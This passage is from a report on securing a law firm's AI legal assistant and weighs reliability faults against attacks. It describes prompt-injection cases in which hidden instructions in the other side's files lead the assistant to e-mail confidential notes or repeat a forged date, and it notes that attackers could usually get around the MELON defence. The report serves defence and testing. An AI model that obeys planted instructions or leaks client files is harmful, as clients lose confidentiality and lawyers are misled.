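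The forged note is the hardest failure to stop automatically because the answer matches its source, as with the false wiki page. The firm can reduce the harm by having the assistant say where the date comes from. "The other side's delivery note gives 3 March" is true even if the note is forged, and it shows the lawyer whose evidence the date depends on. Ordinary software can add the sender's name from the firm's records, so the attribution doesn't depend on the model.

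Human approval can help with every failure, but each failure requires a different check. A lawyer who reads a memo through and clicks "approve" may not have done any of these checks. Checking an e-mail's recipient takes a few seconds, but if a memo cites twelve cases and the relevant part of each takes five minutes to read, checking the citations takes an hour, and the firm has to allow for that time.

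How well permission limits prevent misaddressed e-mails depends on how narrow the limits are. A rule that lets the assistant e-mail any client would also let it e-mail the wrong one. Du and colleagues' system, RATION, can take a narrower limit from the user's request. In their example, a user asks an agent to process a price quote and send an acknowledgement to a named recipient. The quote contains a planted instruction to send it to an outside auditor, and RATION blocks that e-mail because the address is different. The same rule would stop the assistant from e-mailing the wrong client, unless the lawyer had named that client by mistake.

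RATION's limits on the number of tool calls will sometimes interrupt ordinary work. By default, it sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, so about one ordinary task in twenty will exceed it. After each interruption, it raises the limit by 50% to avoid stopping the agent repeatedly.

Legal work complicates sanitisation and attack detection. Hidden text in a filing can be evidence, as it was in the Connecticut case, so the firm should clean a copy and keep the original. A lawyer also can't ignore a document just because a detector flagged it. The firm could send flagged files to a person, or let the assistant read them only in a session without e-mail.

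### Retrieval and majority voting

Retrieval makes an invented case less likely, but it can also bring an adversary's text into the model's input. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open-source community, publishes a list of the ten main risks for products built on language models. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in its 2025 list, recommends retrieval from trusted databases to reduce fabrication. But the 2026 list also includes weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many retrieval systems use to find text, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

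The firm can get much of the benefit without the added risk by separating its sources. The assistant can answer questions about the law by searching only the court database, where the other side can't add judgments. It needs the outsiders' files only for questions about the facts of the dispute.

Majority voting can also help or harm. The software runs the same request several times and keeps the most common answer. Let q be the chance that one run fails, and assume that the failed runs all give the same wrong answer. With three independent runs, the chance that at least two fail is

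3q² − 2q³

| Chance that one run fails | At least two of three fail | At least one of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

Voting reduces a random error that occurs in 10% of runs to 2.8%. But if an attacker finds an instruction that works 90% of the time, voting raises its success rate to 97%, because every run reads the same file. The forged note would probably mislead nearly every run.

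The last column matters if each run can send e-mail, because a single hijacked run can then leak the notes. The software should therefore take the vote before any run can act. Voting can resist a malicious file if most runs never read it, for example because each reads a different source. This works for a point of law covered by many decisions, but not for the delivery date if only one document gives it.

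### Starting with what the assistant can do

The firm should first ask whether the assistant needs to send e-mail. If it only writes drafts for a lawyer to send, a hidden instruction can't get the notes e-mailed without the lawyer's help, and a wrong address causes harm only if the lawyer misses it. This adds little work. Under the rule David C recommends, the assistant would lose permission to send e-mail anyway whenever it had read a file from the other side.

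OWASP gives similar advice about what it calls excessive agency, which covers damaging actions after "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model. This definition includes both the hidden instruction and the misaddressed e-mail. OWASP recommends giving agents as few tools, functions and permissions as possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

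Restricting e-mail does nothing about errors in the memo itself. For those, the firm can do the following:

- have software copy citations from the court database and reject any that aren't there
- run a verifier on each description of a case, then have a lawyer read the cases on which the advice depends
- clean copies of incoming files, and display the assistant's answers without active links, forms or outside images
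- name the sender whenever a fact comes from an outsider's file

An attack detector can come last, because the firm can't rely on it and somebody has to deal with its false alarms.

### What 300 correct answers prove

Before releasing the assistant, the firm can draw 300 random questions from those its lawyers have asked in the past, and have lawyers check every citation in the answers. Let p be the true share of answers with at least one error. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is

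(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true rate p were 1%, the test would come out clean 4.9% of the time, and less often if the rate were higher. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

If n cases produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. One error in 300 cases raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

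A good system can easily fail such a test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. A larger test that allows a few errors is fairer. Three or fewer errors in 775 cases also shows the rate is below 1%, and the same system would pass about 46% of the time.

The limit applies only if future use resembles the sample, and several things can weaken it:

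- Lawyers may ask harder questions once they have the assistant. A new model version or case database can also change the error rate.
- The limit applies to the average question. If only 30 of the 300 questions concern maritime law, a clean result there shows only that the error rate for maritime law is below about 10%.
- Reviewers can miss errors. If they miss one in five, the limit rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.
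- If the firm fixes the errors it finds and repeats the same 300 questions, a clean result shows only that the fixes work on those questions. It needs a new random sample to estimate the error rate.

The test is also too small to reliably detect rare failures with serious consequences. If the assistant misaddresses one e-mail in 5,000, it has a 94% chance of sending 300 test e-mails without a mistake. At 50 e-mails a day, though, it would misaddress one about every 100 days. For this failure, having a lawyer send the drafts is more useful than measuring the rate.

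### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers also try 300 attacks and all of them fail. The same calculation gives a limit of 1%, but only for the success rate of further attacks drawn at random from the same collection. The other side in a lawsuit looks for an attack that works instead of drawing one at random, so the result doesn't limit how often it succeeds. The firm should record what the testers knew about the defences and how many attempts they made, so that it knows which attackers the result covers.

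Rules that ordinary software enforces are easier to test. Suppose that the software decides whether to allow an action from only four facts:

- the type of action, of which there are four
- the recipient, who may be this matter's client, another client or anyone else
- whether the assistant has read an outsider's file
- whether a lawyer has approved the action

These make 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and a script can try them all in place of the model, much as Alhindi used a script to make every call an attack required. If the software blocks each forbidden combination, no wording in a file can get around the rule, as long as the software enforces it correctly and has the four facts right. Testers can then concentrate on whether those two conditions hold, for example by trying to forge an approval or change a client's address in the firm's records.

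### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose that a client complains that a memo gives the wrong delivery date. The firm can investigate in five steps:

1. Save the evidence, including the exact text the model received, its answer, every tool call, the original files and the model version.
2. Repeat the request about 20 times in a copy of the system that can't send anything. One repetition shows little, because the answers vary.
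3. Repeat it without the outsiders' files and compare how often the wrong date appears.
4. Search all the sources for the wrong date.
5. Find out who wrote the text that caused the failure, and who benefits from it.

The firm can take the first step only if it was already keeping records. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. These logs will contain clients' confidential information, so the firm has to protect them as carefully as the files themselves.

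Comparing runs with and without the outsiders' files shows whether those files caused the failure. If the wrong date appears in 18 of 20 runs with the files and in none of 20 without them, the files almost certainly caused it. If it appears in 4 runs with the files and 2 without, the firm needs more runs, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about a third of the time. Removing a whole file can also remove information the assistant needs, so it may be better to delete only the suspicious passage.

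Some defences make a similar comparison while an agent is working. Du and colleagues describe two, MELON and AttriGuard, which rerun a task to check whether outside content caused a tool call. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could usually get around MELON. Investigators making the comparison after a failure have an advantage, because the attacker can no longer adjust the file.

The search in the fourth step separates several causes. If the date appears in no source, the model made it up. If the right date is in the source that the assistant cited, the model misread it. If the delivery note contains the wrong date, the error came from the note, and the model may have worked as intended. The investigators should search both the displayed page and the text that the software extracted from it, because a hidden instruction appears only in the extracted text.

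When an e-mail goes to the wrong address, the tool log may show where the address came from. If it came from the client list and the failure also occurs without the outsiders' files, the cause is probably a mistake. An address that appears only in the other side's file suggests an attack, although it may be there for an innocent reason.

The fact that a wrong date favours the sender is only weak evidence that it is deliberate. Suppose that one in 20 wrong dates in such files is deliberate, that deliberate errors always favour the sender, and that honest ones do so half the time. If a wrong date favours the sender, the chance that it is deliberate rises from 5% to about 10%. The firm needs other evidence, such as the carrier's records or the file's editing history.

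### Repairing a fault and containing an attack

If the assistant made a mistake on its own, the firm can treat it as a quality fault. The firm corrects the memo, tells everyone who relied on it and searches past answers for the same error. It then changes the system and tests it on new questions. The firm may need to act quickly if a court deadline is close, but nobody is trying to make the failure happen again.

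In a security incident, the attacker may still have access or may try again, so the firm should first stop further damage by suspending the assistant's e-mail, isolating the files and replacing any passwords or keys the attacker could have reached. It then needs to find out which other sessions read the same file and whether the assistant saved anything from it to memory. The repair also has to work against reworded versions of the attack.

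The firm often won't know at first whether an unexplained action was a reliability failure or an attack. It makes sense to treat it as an attack until the evidence suggests otherwise, because suspending e-mail for a day is usually a small inconvenience, while a second leak can't be undone.

Some duties apply whether or not an attacker caused the failure. EU data protection law, for example, treats accidental disclosure of personal data as a breach, so the firm may have to report a misaddressed e-mail.

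The firm also needs a place to record both kinds of failure. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used their taxonomy to give its security responders a standard process for classifying machine-learning vulnerabilities. A companion document rates the severity of these vulnerabilities alongside those in ordinary software. But invented cases don't fit easily into security records. Singh and colleagues matched the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. Prompt injection has its own entry, but they found no direct equivalent for misinformation. They attribute misinformation to how models generate text rather than to a flaw in the software. A firm that records only catalogued flaws could lose track of its most common errors.

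### What official documents ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, in 2024. It lists "confabulation", its term for fabrication, separately from information security, which includes prompt injection. It suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use. Its security suggestions include having testers try attacks such as prompt injection.

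OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection first and misinformation seventh. OWASP recommends reducing misinformation by basing output on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also recommends that operators assume a prompt injection attack will eventually succeed and limit what the model can do.

This year, the project checked the experts' ranking against real incidents for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Ranked by number of incidents alone, misinformation would have been among the leading risks, and prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP argues that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach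 public databases. Some of the gap may also exist because judges often describe invented cases in public decisions, while the victim of a successful injection may never notice it.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity as saying that excessive agency rose to third place and was the risk on which experts and incident records agreed most closely. That supports starting with the assistant's permissions. Beyond that, a law firm can't use the ranking to divide its budget, because it covers all kinds of products. The ranking puts fabrication seventh, but a legal assistant's operator should probably give it more weight, since courts have already recorded more than 2,000 decisions about invented material.

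ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223) in 2025 and adopted an updated version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. Both versions have 13 principles, which cover security from a system's design to its disposal. They include assessing threats, documenting data and prompts, testing the system and monitoring its behaviour. No principle is specifically about factual accuracy, although the definition of sanitisation includes removing errors as well as malicious content.

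Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for both reliability and security, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). The instructions for such a system must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup plans. A separate paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to change the system's use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 sets no maximum error rate. Testing the system on a sample of 300 questions could help a provider support the accuracy figure it declares.

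These requirements don't apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two starting dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the administration of justice.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

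The firm's assistant may never fall under Article 15. The high-risk category for justice covers systems that help judges or people who resolve disputes outside court. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a system that analyses the facts of a case, finds precedents for a judge and suggests how they apply. A search by keyword or area of law is outside the category. A law firm's own research tool isn't among the examples, but similar software could be high-risk if a court used it to apply the law to a case.

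Article 4 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, already applies to firms in the EU that use an assistant like this. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account how they use the system and whom it affects. They don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.
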